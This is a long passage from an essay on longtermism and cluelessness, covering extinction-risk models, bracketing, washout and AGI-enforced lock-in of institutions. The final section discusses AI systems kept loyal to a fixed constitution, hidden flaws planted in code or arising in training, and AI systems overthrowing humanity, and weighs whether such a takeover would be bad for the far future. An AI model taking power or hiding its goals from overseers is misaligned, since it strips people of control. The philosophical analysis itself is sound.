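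In the argument that won him first prize, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise credences but denies that they leave people with no preferences. In an invented example of how this works, a donor has three options and considers two assignments of probabilities reasonable.

| | Expected value on the first assignment | Expected value on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 10 |
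| Option C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

If A, B and C are the only options, maximality permits C, since neither A nor B beats C on both assignments. But tossing a coin between A and B beats C on both, so the donor is justified in preferring the coin toss to C. If there are real choices like this, some preferences are justified. Thornley suggests that people rule out options that are best on no assignment and choose one that is uniquely best on some assignment.

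Clifton called the argument neat but said it had not persuaded him. He thought that being best on one assignment is very weak support for an option, because the same option may be terrible on another. His example is someone who works for a relatively responsible AI laboratory. Staying may be best on one assignment, and leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development may be best on another. He also doubted that people can tell which options are best on no assignment, or that they must prefer a coin toss to those options. His objections do not refute Thornley's logical point, but they make it much less useful to someone with money to give away.

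Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that maximality is too abrupt. A single dissenting assignment, however odd, can turn a clear preference into none. He proposed that preferences come in degrees, and gave a possible measure:

degree = difference between the midpoints of the two ranges ÷ sum of their half-widths.

For the donation worth between −990 and +1,210, the midpoint is 110 and the half-width is 1,100. Not giving is worth exactly zero, so the degree of preference for giving is

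110 ÷ 1,100 = 0.1.

This is a weak preference for giving. If the degree were 1, the donation's range would only just touch zero, and above 1, maximality would favour giving too.

Clifton's main worry was that nobody knows exactly where such ranges end, and the example shows why this matters. If the worst reasonable estimate of the long-run value were −1,300 instead of −1,000, the total would run from −1,290 to +1,210. The midpoint would fall to −40, so by this measure it would be better not to give. Mogensen was unsure how to understand a preference that comes in degrees, because whether to prefer one act to another seems to be a yes-or-no question.

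### Leaving out what nobody can judge

The other essay in second place, by someone writing as Impartial Partially, defended a form of bracketing, a proposal that Kollin and colleagues discussed in 2025. Under bracketing, people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The girl is clearly better off if the donor gives. If nobody can tell whether anyone else will be better or worse off, the donor should buy the nets.

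Cowen argued in 2006 for a related idea. An asteroid might soon destroy the world, in which case only the near effects of an act would count. If everything else is truly incalculable, he argued, that possibility should decide the choice. But an incalculable effect is not the same as no effect, and bracketing is at least an attempt to justify leaving it out.

The result depends on how one divides up the effects. Suppose an act makes Amina worse off by 1. It also makes either Bo or Chen better off by 5 and the other worse off by 1. The evidence permits any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 that Bo is the one who gains.

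| | Amina | Bo | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo is lucky | −1 | +5 | −1 | +3 |
| Chen is lucky | −1 | −1 | +5 | +3 |

Bottom-up bracketing considers people one at a time. The expected effects on Bo and Chen could each be positive or negative, so both drop out. Only Amina is left, and she is worse off, so the verdict is against the act. Top-down bracketing starts with the largest group whose total effect is clear. Here that group is all three people, who are certain to gain a total of 3, so the verdict is in favour.

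Impartial Partially argues for the bottom-up version, because altruists care about particular people and only Amina has a definite complaint. The essay moved DiGiovanni towards this view. But the view implies that altruists should avoid an act that is certain to do more good than harm in total, which is hard for them to accept.

Mogensen raised a further problem about who counts as a particular person. We could use the name Lucky for whichever of Bo and Chen will gain, and Twiggy for whichever will lose. The act is then certain to be better for Lucky and worse for Twiggy, so nobody drops out and even the bottom-up version favours it, although only the names have changed. DiGiovanni suggested starting from moments in people's lives instead of whole people, which might give different answers again.

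The main difficulty for donors is that bracketing may not give them an answer. DiGiovanni thinks that buying nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Bracketing doesn't set those people aside, and nobody knows how their gains and losses compare, so the donor is as clueless as before. If bracketing does favor buying nets, that is because it leaves nearly all of the distant future out of the decision. It may then be a good way to choose a charity, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to choose the far future.

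## Preventing human extinction: whether the effect lasts

Preventing human extinction is the strongest proposed exception to the epistemic obstacle. If humanity dies out in the next century, there will be no people in the year 10,000. Anyone can foresee this without knowing anything about the politics, technology or religion of the next eight thousand years. If humanity survives the century, there may well be people then. So someone who prevents extinction may make an enormous difference to the far future, and may be able to foresee this.

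### A state that lasts

Tarsney lists four requirements for improving the far future by bringing about a persistent state, one that tends to last once it begins. The state has to be better than its alternative, people have to be able to make it more likely, and it has to last. The alternative has to last too. Suppose campaigners win women the vote in 1920 in a country that would otherwise have granted it in 1945. Even if women keep the vote for ten thousand years, the campaign gave them only 25 extra years of it.

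Extinction meets the last requirement better than almost anything else, because it is permanent. But some threats to humanity are predictable only because nobody needs to do anything more about them. In his 2019 talk, Tarsney was confident that humanity won't die out from everybody forgetting to drink for a week, since people already make sure to drink. The dangers that a donor might reduce are harder to predict.

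Two kinds of event can cancel the effect of saving humanity. Humanity may later die out from some other cause. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. In Tarsney's model, once either has happened, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the original danger. He writes r for the expected number of such events per year and assumes that r stays constant. The chance that the effect of saving humanity lasts for t years is then

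e^(−rt).

If the annual risk of extinction, r, is one in a million, the chance that humanity lasts a million years is e⁻¹, or 0.37. If r is one in ten thousand, the risk is still only about 1 per cent a century, which most people would call fairly safe, but the chance of lasting a million years falls to e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That is roughly the chance of tossing 144 heads in a row.

Bernard's model gave distant forecasts less weight because their errors grow. Tarsney's gives distant effects less weight because other events overtake them.

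### What a million dollars buys

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is a health programme in poor countries that can save a life for about $3,000, so the money saves about 333 people. If each gains 30 years of healthy life, the total is about 10,000 healthy years. The second is work on preventing extinction, such as research on new diseases. For this work, he counts only the benefits that come more than a thousand years from now.

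He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving them by at least one percentage point. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, so its share of the increase is

p = 0.01 × 20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

He calls this value of p, two parts in a hundred trillion (2 × 10⁻¹⁴), deliberately low. Early efforts usually achieve more than later ones, and another estimate he cites implies a p of 10⁻⁷, which is five million times as large.

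In the steady version of the model, people never leave the solar system. They enjoy 6 billion healthy years of life every year until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about 500 million years. With v for the healthy years in each year and T for the time left, the expected value of the grant is

p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (p × v ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−rT)).

Here p × v is 0.00012, so the grant beats the health programme's 10,000 healthy years only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 80 million years. Tarsney thinks this is very demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone be higher than that.

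Even with no cancelling events, the grant would be worth only 60,000 healthy years, six times as much as the health programme. If the population settled at a tenth of Tarsney's figure, the grant would be worth less than the health programme however safe the world was. According to an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad objects that longtermists expect future populations to be about as large as resources allow, although fertility has fallen below replacement as countries have become richer. A reply in the thread is that low fertility won't last, because people who want large families will have more descendants.

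If we guess more generously that p is 10⁻¹⁰ and that people in the solar system enjoy a hundred times as many healthy years, the grant wins whenever r is below 0.006, which is a risk of about 45 per cent a century. So reasonable changes to two guesses raise the threshold by a factor of 500,000.

### Settling the stars

In the other version, people start to settle the stars a thousand years from now. They spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and an average star supports 300 million of them. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the value of each year grows roughly with the cube of time. The calculation then depends on

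∫₀^∞ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6 ÷ r⁴.

Dividing r by ten multiplies the value by ten thousand, if most of that value comes while the settlers are still in the Milky Way.

Suppose r is one in ten thousand. The expected benefit per year is greatest after 30,000 years, when settlers would have travelled 3,000 light years and reached about 2.5 million stars. The chance that the grant's effect would last that long is e⁻³, or 5 per cent, but some 750 trillion people would be alive then. The table gives the value of the grant as a multiple of the health programme's.

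| Cancelling events (r) | Chance the effect lasts a million years | Value if people stay in the solar system | Value if they settle space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | below 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.00005 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.37 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million years | 0.99 | 1.2 | about 450 billion |

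The grant is now the better option if r is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds it plausible but not obvious that the true rate is lower. He is fairly confident that r is below one in a hundred, but he can't rule out a rate as low as one in 10²⁰. It is hard to be more precise, partly because estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

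### Small chances of enormous futures

A donor who doesn't know r should average the results for different values of r, rather than calculate a single result from the average r. Suppose the donor thinks one in ten thousand and one in a million are equally likely. The effect has a 0.37 chance of lasting a million years at the lower value and almost no chance at the higher one, so the average is about 0.18. Using the average of the two rates would give about 10⁻²².

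Tarsney uses this to strengthen the case for the grant. He thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than a one in a thousand chance. He thinks the same about an r of one in a million or lower, if people do settle space. The chance of both is then at least one in a million, and

47 million × 0.000001 = 47.

So the grant is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Tarsney also considers faster ships and computers that use a star's whole energy output to run happy simulated minds. If he gives the ships a one in a hundred chance and the computers one in a million, the multiple rises to 160 billion. A reviewer suggested that the right probability for such things might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney found this overconfident but admitted his own minimum figures were partly subjective.

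The factor of 47 comes almost entirely from outcomes in which the grant saves humanity, people settle space and r is low. The chance of all this is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

Someone who made one such grant every second since the Big Bang would have less than a 1 per cent chance of even one success. Many people doubt that anyone should act on such small chances, and philosophers call the willingness to do so fanaticism. Tarsney concludes that the case for the grant looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. For others, it may depend on plausible but far from certain assumptions, such as that p is much larger and that people have a good chance of settling space.

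*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, denies that longtermists have to rely on tiny probabilities. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. If he is right, the future may have a good chance of being long, but the chance that a particular donor's million dollars saves it can still be tiny.

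### Danger in every later century

People who worry about extinction often think the danger is very high now. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that such estimates may make prevention less important, even though they seem to make it more so.

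In the simplest model he uses, every century that people live through has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk R of extinction. If humanity survives this century, then the value of this century and all later ones comes to v ÷ R. With a risk of 20 per cent, that is five centuries' worth. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × R, so the gain is

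f × R × (v ÷ R) = f × v.

If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the gain from halving this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 0.1 to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, and halving a risk of 2 per cent adds 0.01 to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty. Both gains equal half a century's worth of value. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would add only one century's worth.

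Thorstad then supposes that later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people are alive. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of the present century's value.

| Risk in every century | Value stays the same | Century n is worth n times as much | Century n is worth n² times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
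| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | about 5 million |

The gain is enormous only if the risk is low and the future grows quickly. Tarsney's model gives the same result. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent a century for ever, his grant would be worth about 0.00002 times as much as the health programme, even with space settlement.

The usual reply is that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in each of five centuries, including this one, and 0.01 per cent in each century afterward. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent then adds about 82 centuries to humanity's expected survival. If the later risk falls only to 1 per cent, the same cut adds about 0.9 of a century.

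Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall in risk is weak. Tarsney considers it plausible but speculative. He points out that a hundred years ago people could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry experts today, and that colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids much better than from engineered diseases or hostile AI. He counts benefits only after a thousand years, when a dangerous period may be over, but the risk would still have to stay low for tens of thousands of years.

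This weakens the case's original appeal. Preventing extinction was supposed to have a foreseeable effect whatever the details of the future, but how long the effect lasts depends on the weapons, governments and technology of later centuries. Uncertainty about the fall in risk also raises the expected value of preventing extinction, though. Someone who gives the large fall only a 1 per cent chance still values the cut at about 0.9 of a century, nine times its value without any fall. That is a good reason to reduce the risk, but it is well short of the astronomical value that some longtermists claim.

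A commenter in the forum thread raises the related problem that reducing the risk of extinction in one year may simply postpone it to the next. The commenter knows of no model of how a safer decade leads to lasting safety.

### How many acts qualify

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that the long-term effects of an act can sometimes outweigh everything else. His example is the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects that the United States Congress funded to look for dangerous asteroids. Since the 1990s, the projects have found about 95 per cent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $70 million. An asteroid that size hits the Earth about once every 600,000 years.

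Thorstad supposes that such an impact would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and takes 10¹³ as a low estimate of the number of future lives. He reports a cost of about $7 for each future life saved. But the figures he gives imply

10¹³ × (1 ÷ 6,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 1,700 lives,

or about $42,000 a life, which is more than a good health charity needs. To get $7, the one in a million has to be the whole chance that an asteroid ends humanity this century. The survey also wins if there will be a hundred times as many future lives, and many estimates are far higher than that. So this example too depends on how long humanity will last.

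He thinks few other acts are like this one. The effects of most acts die away quickly, and people usually can't tell whether those that last will be good or bad. Riley Harris, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, reports that half a century after the bombing of cities in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no effect on population, poverty or consumption. People also often fail to think of the act that would do most for the far future. Asteroid surveys avoid these problems because extinction lasts, astronomers can predict orbits very well, and Congress knew it could pay for a survey.

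One participant in the forum thread replies that anybody with a dollar can give it to a group that helps track asteroids, such as the B612 Foundation. Every decision about where to give money therefore includes an option with large and foreseeable effects on the far future. If that option is also worth more than the best health charity, Thorstad's exception covers all such decisions. This is a fair point about his definition, because it concerns the options people have. But another participant suspects that asteroid surveys already have enough money, in which case an extra dollar would do little. Most longtermists also prefer to spend money on other dangers, where predictions are much worse. The same participant notes that longtermists disagree about whether some work meant to make AI safe reduces the danger or adds to it.

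### Whether the effects wash out

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, presses this doubt in an essay for The Latecomer. His "washout argument" is that no one can justifiably expect anything they do now to have a noticeable good effect more than a billion years away. He therefore thinks people should give no weight to the welfare of anyone living then.

Part of the argument concerns time. Suppose that an act's good effect has a 10 per cent chance of continuing through each million years. After a billion years, the chance that it still continues is

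0.1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰,

and multiplying this by trillions of happy lives makes no difference. Schwitzgebel calls the 10 per cent very optimistic. It corresponds to an r of 0.0000023 in Tarsney's model. If people stay in the solar system, a grant whose effects fade at that rate is worth only about 0.005 of the health programme. If they settle space, though, it is worth well over 33,000 times as much, because nearly all the benefit comes in the first few million years. Schwitzgebel's figures therefore support his conclusion about a billion years but leave a million years open. The two philosophers are closer here than they seem, since Tarsney also suspects that we should be concerned with thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

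Schwitzgebel also doubts that we know which acts make extinction less likely, and shows this with a deliberately shocking example. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a century. A nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors so much that the risk falls to 1.9 per cent for the next 10,000 years. The chance of surviving those years is

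without the war: 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3 per cent
with the war: 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰ = 14.0 per cent.

By this reasoning, someone who wants humanity to last should start a nuclear war. Schwitzgebel doesn't believe this, but uses it to show how easily such calculations can support opposite conclusions. If the fright lowered the risk only to 1.95 per cent, the war would bring no advantage, and nobody could measure a difference of 0.05 percentage points.

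The example works because what people learn from the war affects the risk in every later century. Finding an asteroid affects how people behave much less, if at all. But Thorstad notes the worry that asteroid research could lead to technology for deflecting asteroids, which might be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. Schwitzgebel's doubt is therefore strongest about efforts to change how people behave and weakest about simple natural dangers. However, the dangers that many experts consider greatest come from people.

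He still thinks people should worry about extinction. He would base that concern on modest guesses about the next few hundred years, when extinction would kill several billion people.

### Whether survival would be good

All these calculations count humanity's survival as a benefit. If the average future year is bad, v is negative, and saving humanity does more harm the longer the future lasts.

MacAskill is cautiously optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake, so the best futures are much more likely than the worst. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) agree about motives but deny that this makes a good future likely. They argue that people often harm others by mistake or as a side effect of helping themselves and their families, and that harm is much easier to do than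 good. Almost any driver could kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. Neglect is also enough to ruin a good life, which takes constant work to maintain.

They add that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure, which MacAskill also accepts. Suppose a good future is worth 1 a year and a bad one −3. Survival then has a positive expected value only if the chance of a good future is above 0.75.

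Persson and Savulescu's argument seems too strong in one respect. Harm has always been easier than help, yet they assume, as MacAskill does, that most people alive today have lives worth living. Something must have offset that imbalance. Perhaps people repair the damage they do and make rules against doing it. But modern weapons and technology spread the effects of mistakes more widely, so the past may be a poor guide. Persson and Savulescu think humanity would need to improve its moral character, partly by biological means, to make a good future safe.

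Schwitzgebel goes further and offers an argument for a quiet extinction, in which people simply stop having children. Suppose the Earth is worth 100 a year with people on it and 1 without them. Suppose also that humanity will otherwise destroy itself within 10,000 years, and take so many other species with it that the Earth is worth only 0.5 a year afterward. Over a billion years, the total is about 500 million if people carry on and 1,000 million if they stop having children now. He thinks this argument is as plausible as the usual ones for survival, though he doesn't recommend acting on it.

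The result depends on humanity being almost certain to destroy itself. If humanity had even a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting the whole billion years in good condition, its survival would be as good as its extinction. Schwitzgebel answers that if people were gone, other animals, perhaps descended from dolphins, might build a gentler and longer-lasting civilisation. He would sooner bet on them than on us. Nobody has evidence that could settle this bet, but his argument shows that knowing extinction will last isn't enough to know that preventing it is good.

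People disagree about values here as well as facts. Some philosophers hold that bringing new happy people into existence is neither good nor bad. They would give no weight to most of the numbers in Tarsney's table, although they can still oppose extinction for the sake of people already alive.

### Survival leaves the choice open

Suppose that survival is good, and that an asteroid survey one day gives people enough warning to prevent an impact. The members of Congress who voted for the survey will have helped humanity survive, but they will have had no influence on whether future people are free, what those people value, or whether competition leads to outcomes that hardly anyone wants.

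In a draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill discuss reducing the risk of early extinction separately from influencing which lasting state a surviving civilisation ends up in. Reducing the risk does little to influence that state. If a surviving humanity has a 0.13 chance of choosing its future, raising the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the chance of a chosen future only from 0.104 to 0.117. The chance of a future that nobody chose rises much more, from 0.696 to 0.783.

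Humanity still has to survive to choose its future. But choosing the future also requires making one kind of surviving civilisation more likely than another, and that difference has to last. Extinction lasts because nobody is left to reverse it. In a surviving civilisation, each generation can undo what the last one did, unless something such as permanent institutions prevents it.

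## Lasting AI-run institutions: steering in place of foresight

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C all winter without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating on or off. If an institution could do the same for a civilisation, its founders could choose how the world turns out without knowing what will happen along the way.

A simple model shows how much steering could achieve. Suppose that events push a society away from its intended course by about one unit a year, in a random direction. If nobody corrects the course, the typical distance from it after t years is √t, which comes to 1,000 units after a million years. Now suppose that an institution removes half of the deviation it finds each year. The typical distance settles at

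1 ÷ √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 1.15 units

and stays there for as long as the institution keeps working, although nobody has predicted a single push. But the institution has to measure the deviation correctly. If its gauge is wrong by five units, it will hold the society about five units off course just as steadily. It also has to last, and no human institution has lasted anywhere near a million years.

### How a goal could outlast its makers

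Assadi thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can, might allow institutions to last. People pass on their values mainly in writing, which loses some of the meaning, and books can burn. People also die, and their successors often disagree with them. An AGI system could store very complicated values exactly and protect the computers that hold them. It need not age, and its owners could copy it like any other software and reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted.

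Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed this idea at length in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). They argue that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, who now works at that research organisation, describes how a dominant country, company or alliance might use such a system to preserve a constitution:

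1. It trains an AGI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the system the power to enforce it, for example by building all police and military machines to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the system's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the systems in charge still have the same goals after years of learning.

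MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution means. Unlike a written constitution, this system could at least try to answer questions about cases its drafters never considered. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty.

People usually call the result lock-in, but they use the word in different ways. *Here Are The Pathways* uses it for a feature of the world, typically a bad one, that becomes stable for centuries or longer, and says that even a precise definition is extremely hard to apply. For Finnveden and his co-authors, a feature is locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less so afterwards. By their definition, the world can keep changing after a lock-in, but only within a narrower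 range.

### Copies that outvote errors

The storage part of the proposal is the easiest to check. Suppose that a system keeps three copies of a goal and that each copy has a 0.01 chance of going wrong in any year, independently of the others. At the end of the year the system compares them, goes by the majority and repairs the odd one out. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

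3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With five copies, at least three have to go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.00001. That is low enough for one year but not for a million, as the table shows.

| Copies | Chance that the majority fails in one year | Chance that it fails at least once in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003 | almost 1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.9999 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.29 |
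| 9 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.0000000004 | 0.0004 |

Each extra pair of copies makes a failure about thirty times less likely. Real computers use error-correcting codes that need less storage, and they can check for errors far more often than once a year. So it seems right that a civilisation with working computers could keep a file intact for a million years.

These figures depend on the copies failing independently. A flaw in the software that all the copies use could corrupt them all at once. If such a fault has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the goal has only an e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005 chance of lasting a million years, whether there are eleven copies or a thousand. And if the founders trained the system on a goal slightly different from the one they meant, every copy will contain the same mistake. Because the copies agree, repairs will preserve the mistake.

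### What the founders still have to foresee

The founders of such an institution wouldn't need to predict wars, harvests or inventions, so they would avoid most of the problems that defeated China's population planners. But they would need to know how the institution would behave, and whether its goals would still be good after the world had changed.

Knowing how an AI system would behave is harder than storing it. Today's neural networks don't keep their goals in a separate file that the founders could read and copy. An exact copy of the weights preserves whatever goals the training produced, but the founders would still have to find out what those goals are. Assadi notes that if future systems resemble much larger versions of today's, they may be no better able to read or change their own code than we are to read or change our brains.

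Even ordinary code can deceive experts who read it. Assadi describes the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to hide malicious behaviour in a program that looks innocent to the judges. In the 2015 contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads. A program had to compare measurements of an object with those of a trusted sample and answer only "yes" or "no". The winning entry changed how many bytes the program compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A hostile partner could try something similar on a shared AI system, and a training process could produce a hidden flaw without anyone intending it.

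The founders could test the system before giving it power, but testing has the limits it had at Onkalo. As a rule of thumb, n years without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 ÷ n a year. After a century without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 per cent a year, which would give the system about a 5 per cent chance of surviving the next century. To show that the rate was below one in a million a year, the founders would need about three million years of tests. They could run 30,000 copies for a century instead, but identical copies in similar conditions are a poor substitute for a long and varied history.

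Even a system that does exactly what its founders intended can only apply the intentions they had. Suppose a constitution gives every adult person one vote, and the world later contains digital minds that can copy themselves. If one voter makes a million copies the night before an election, somebody has to decide whether the copies may vote. The system can consult everything the founders wrote and even reload the original, but if the founders never thought about copying minds, the system will find no answer there and will have to make the choice itself. The more often this happens, the less of the resulting future the founders chose.

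Consulting the original also creates a dilemma, because the original can't judge new cases without learning about the present, but if it learns as much as its successor, it may drift in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention the extreme remedy of preventing all reasoning that might change the system's values. This would halt progress in philosophy.

That would be a serious drawback, because the founders may be wrong about what is good. Madison owned slaves all his life, and the Constitution he helped to write prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. If later judges could have asked him what it meant, and had been bound by his answers, slavery might have lasted longer. Forethought raises a similar worry about people who can design the next generation. If moral progress depends partly on new minds forming their own views, then parents and governments that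 choose those views in advance may end that progress.

The founders could avoid some of this by fixing a procedure instead of an answer. MacAskill includes values that come with a recipe for reflecting and changing among those that might persist. The founders would then have to know that the recipe responds to good arguments rather than to clever manipulation, and that nobody can capture it, but not what people should value in the year 100,000. This is an improvement because people have some experience of which procedures work well, though only from human beings over a few thousand years.

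An institution that steers by feedback also needs a measure of its errors that it can't tamper with. Governments learn that something has gone wrong partly because people complain. MacAskill expects that the subjects of a future dictator would endorse the regime because somebody had designed them to. Their approval would then be no evidence that the regime was good, and Assadi doesn't count the approval of people shaped by competition for the same reason.

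### Whether anything but extinction would last

MacAskill is answering the objection that the effects of everything except extinction wash out, not recommending that anybody lock in a constitution for ever. He looks for what he calls persistent path-dependence. This requires an effect that could easily not have happened, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the distant future to be.

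MacAskill accepts that societies have always changed but denies that they must keep changing. Similarly, a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, and then it stops. Rulers have lost control because they died, because their heirs disagreed with them, or because new inventions and foreign rivals upset their plans. Digital rulers wouldn't have to die. He imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything, new inventions will no longer disturb it.

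At that point, Popper's argument that nobody can predict new knowledge would also be much weaker. But a civilisation would find it hard to know it had reached that point, because a long period without discoveries could instead mean it had stopped looking in the right places.

A ruler doesn't have to secure a million years at once. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If each period carries a 10 per cent risk of losing power, the government has only a

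0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17

chance of getting through all of them. If the risk halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, it has about a 0.81 chance of holding power indefinitely. So lock-in by this route requires the danger to fall quickly. Thorstad pressed the same point against those who expect humanity to become safe from extinction.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking power. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100² = 2,500. If events this century moved the odds to 79 to 21 in either direction, the variance would be 0.79 × 0.21 × 100² ≈ 1,660, about a third lower. People in 2100 could then forecast the far future better than we can, but nobody would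 necessarily have chosen it, because an accident or a rushed treaty can narrow the possibilities just as a deliberate plan can.

MacAskill also argues that extinction is less special than it looks. Tarsney's model allowed for another species or aliens taking humanity's place, and MacAskill thinks this is likely. If most other mammals survive, he thinks a successor species is more likely than not to evolve. If none does, he puts the chance that aliens take our place at about 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation exists here. He makes a similar point about AI systems that overthrow humanity, since they would probably build their own civilisation. To call that outcome bad for the far future, one has to believe their civilisation would be worse than ours. Someone confident enough to make that comparison can't easily refuse to compare a future dominated by the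 United States with one dominated by China.

This works well against people who fear an AI takeover because of its long-run effects but think no one can influence how good the far future is. It won't persuade someone who is clueless about both comparisons. MacAskill's mechanisms mostly support the claim that some effects will last, and his third requirement needs separate support. He offers some in the case of dictatorship, where he thinks the people most likely to seize the world are unusually sadistic, narcissistic or otherwise cruel. It is much less clear how anyone would rank two decent constitutions by their effects after a million years.

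Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, doubts that effects other than extinction will last. She has a strong intuition that the effects of our actions wash out, often within years. She grants that rulers who never die would make lock-in more likely, but argues that new technology has often shifted the balance of power and that powerful AI would bring new technology unusually fast. She also worries that longtermists have changed their priorities partly because of American politics and the behaviour of AI companies, a change that could happen without any new evidence about the far future. Still, she isn't sure that her intuition should count for much in a world so unlike any we have experienced.

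In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill gave a below 1 per cent chance that something happens by 2100 to prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He gave a more than 50 per cent chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He conceded that cluelessness lowers the second figure if the effect also has to be predictable, "but not by enough". He didn't say how far it falls, which someone would need to know in order to act. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, observed that if spreading through space would make humanity's survival permanent, it might do the same for people's ideas and social structures. That is a good reason not to treat extinction as the only lasting state, although it doesn't show which ideas to spread.

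### Leaving the choice to better-informed people

If we know so little about which goals to fix, we could fix as few as possible and let people who know more decide later. MacAskill said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that even as a moral philosopher he has "no clue what that good society looks like". If the medieval Christians he and Greaves describe could have locked in their values, they would have done so with good intentions, and nearly everyone today is glad they couldn't.

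Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless somebody renews them. They could expire after 20 years, or after computers had performed a certain amount of computation, since a society run by fast AI systems might change a great deal in one year. The idea is old. Thomas Jefferson told Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and these took effect four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because they knew the first terms were temporary.

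MacAskill thinks temporary rules especially suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to decide, such as what rights AI systems should have. He would also like to delay claims to resources in space and slow the development of AI, so people have more time to think before settling anything permanently.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses an example to show what a permanent decision can cost. Terrorists with biological weapons pose a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the expected values are

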